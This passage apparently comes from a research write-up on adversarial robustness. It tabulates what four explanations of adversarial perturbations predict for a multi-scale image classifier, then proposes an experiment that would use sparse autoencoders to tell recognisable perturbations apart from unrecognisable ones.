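### Predictions for a multi-scale classifier

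The table sets out what each explanation implies for a classifier that really does require an attack to fool every resolution and every layer.

| Explanation | What a perturbation consists of | How a successful attack should look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Fragile evidence for the target class | Broad tints and textures typical of the target, which people may or may not recognise | New networks learn nothing useful from the perturbations |
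| Hidden recognisable features | A recognisable part that networks share, plus noise | A faint negative of the original object, or the target if there is an obvious way to draw it | Shuffling the part inside the object's outline leaves the attack just as strong |
| Superposition | Small nudges to many unrelated features | Noise or coarse blotches, at a larger perturbation size | The attack changes only a few features, all typical of the target |
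| Mistaken associations, as in Casper and colleagues' attacks | An object that the network wrongly connects with the target | A recognisable object that need not resemble the target | Pasting in a photograph of the object has no effect |

Only the hidden-features explanation gives much support to the all-scales claim, and only for some pairs of classes. Different explanations could also be right about different attacks. Zhang and colleagues found a mixture of recognisable and unrecognisable perturbations, which would be unsurprising if the multi-scale classifier had more than one kind of weakness.

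None of the studies described in this section examined a multi-scale classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fitted probes to the layers of one, but a probe gives class scores without identifying the features behind them. Someone could train sparse autoencoders on those layers, take the perturbations that succeed within 8/255, and have people sort them by whether they are recognisable. If the recognisable perturbations activated a few features typical of the target class and the others activated hundreds of unrelated features, the classifier would have both kinds of weakness, and the number of active features might predict which attacks people can interpret.
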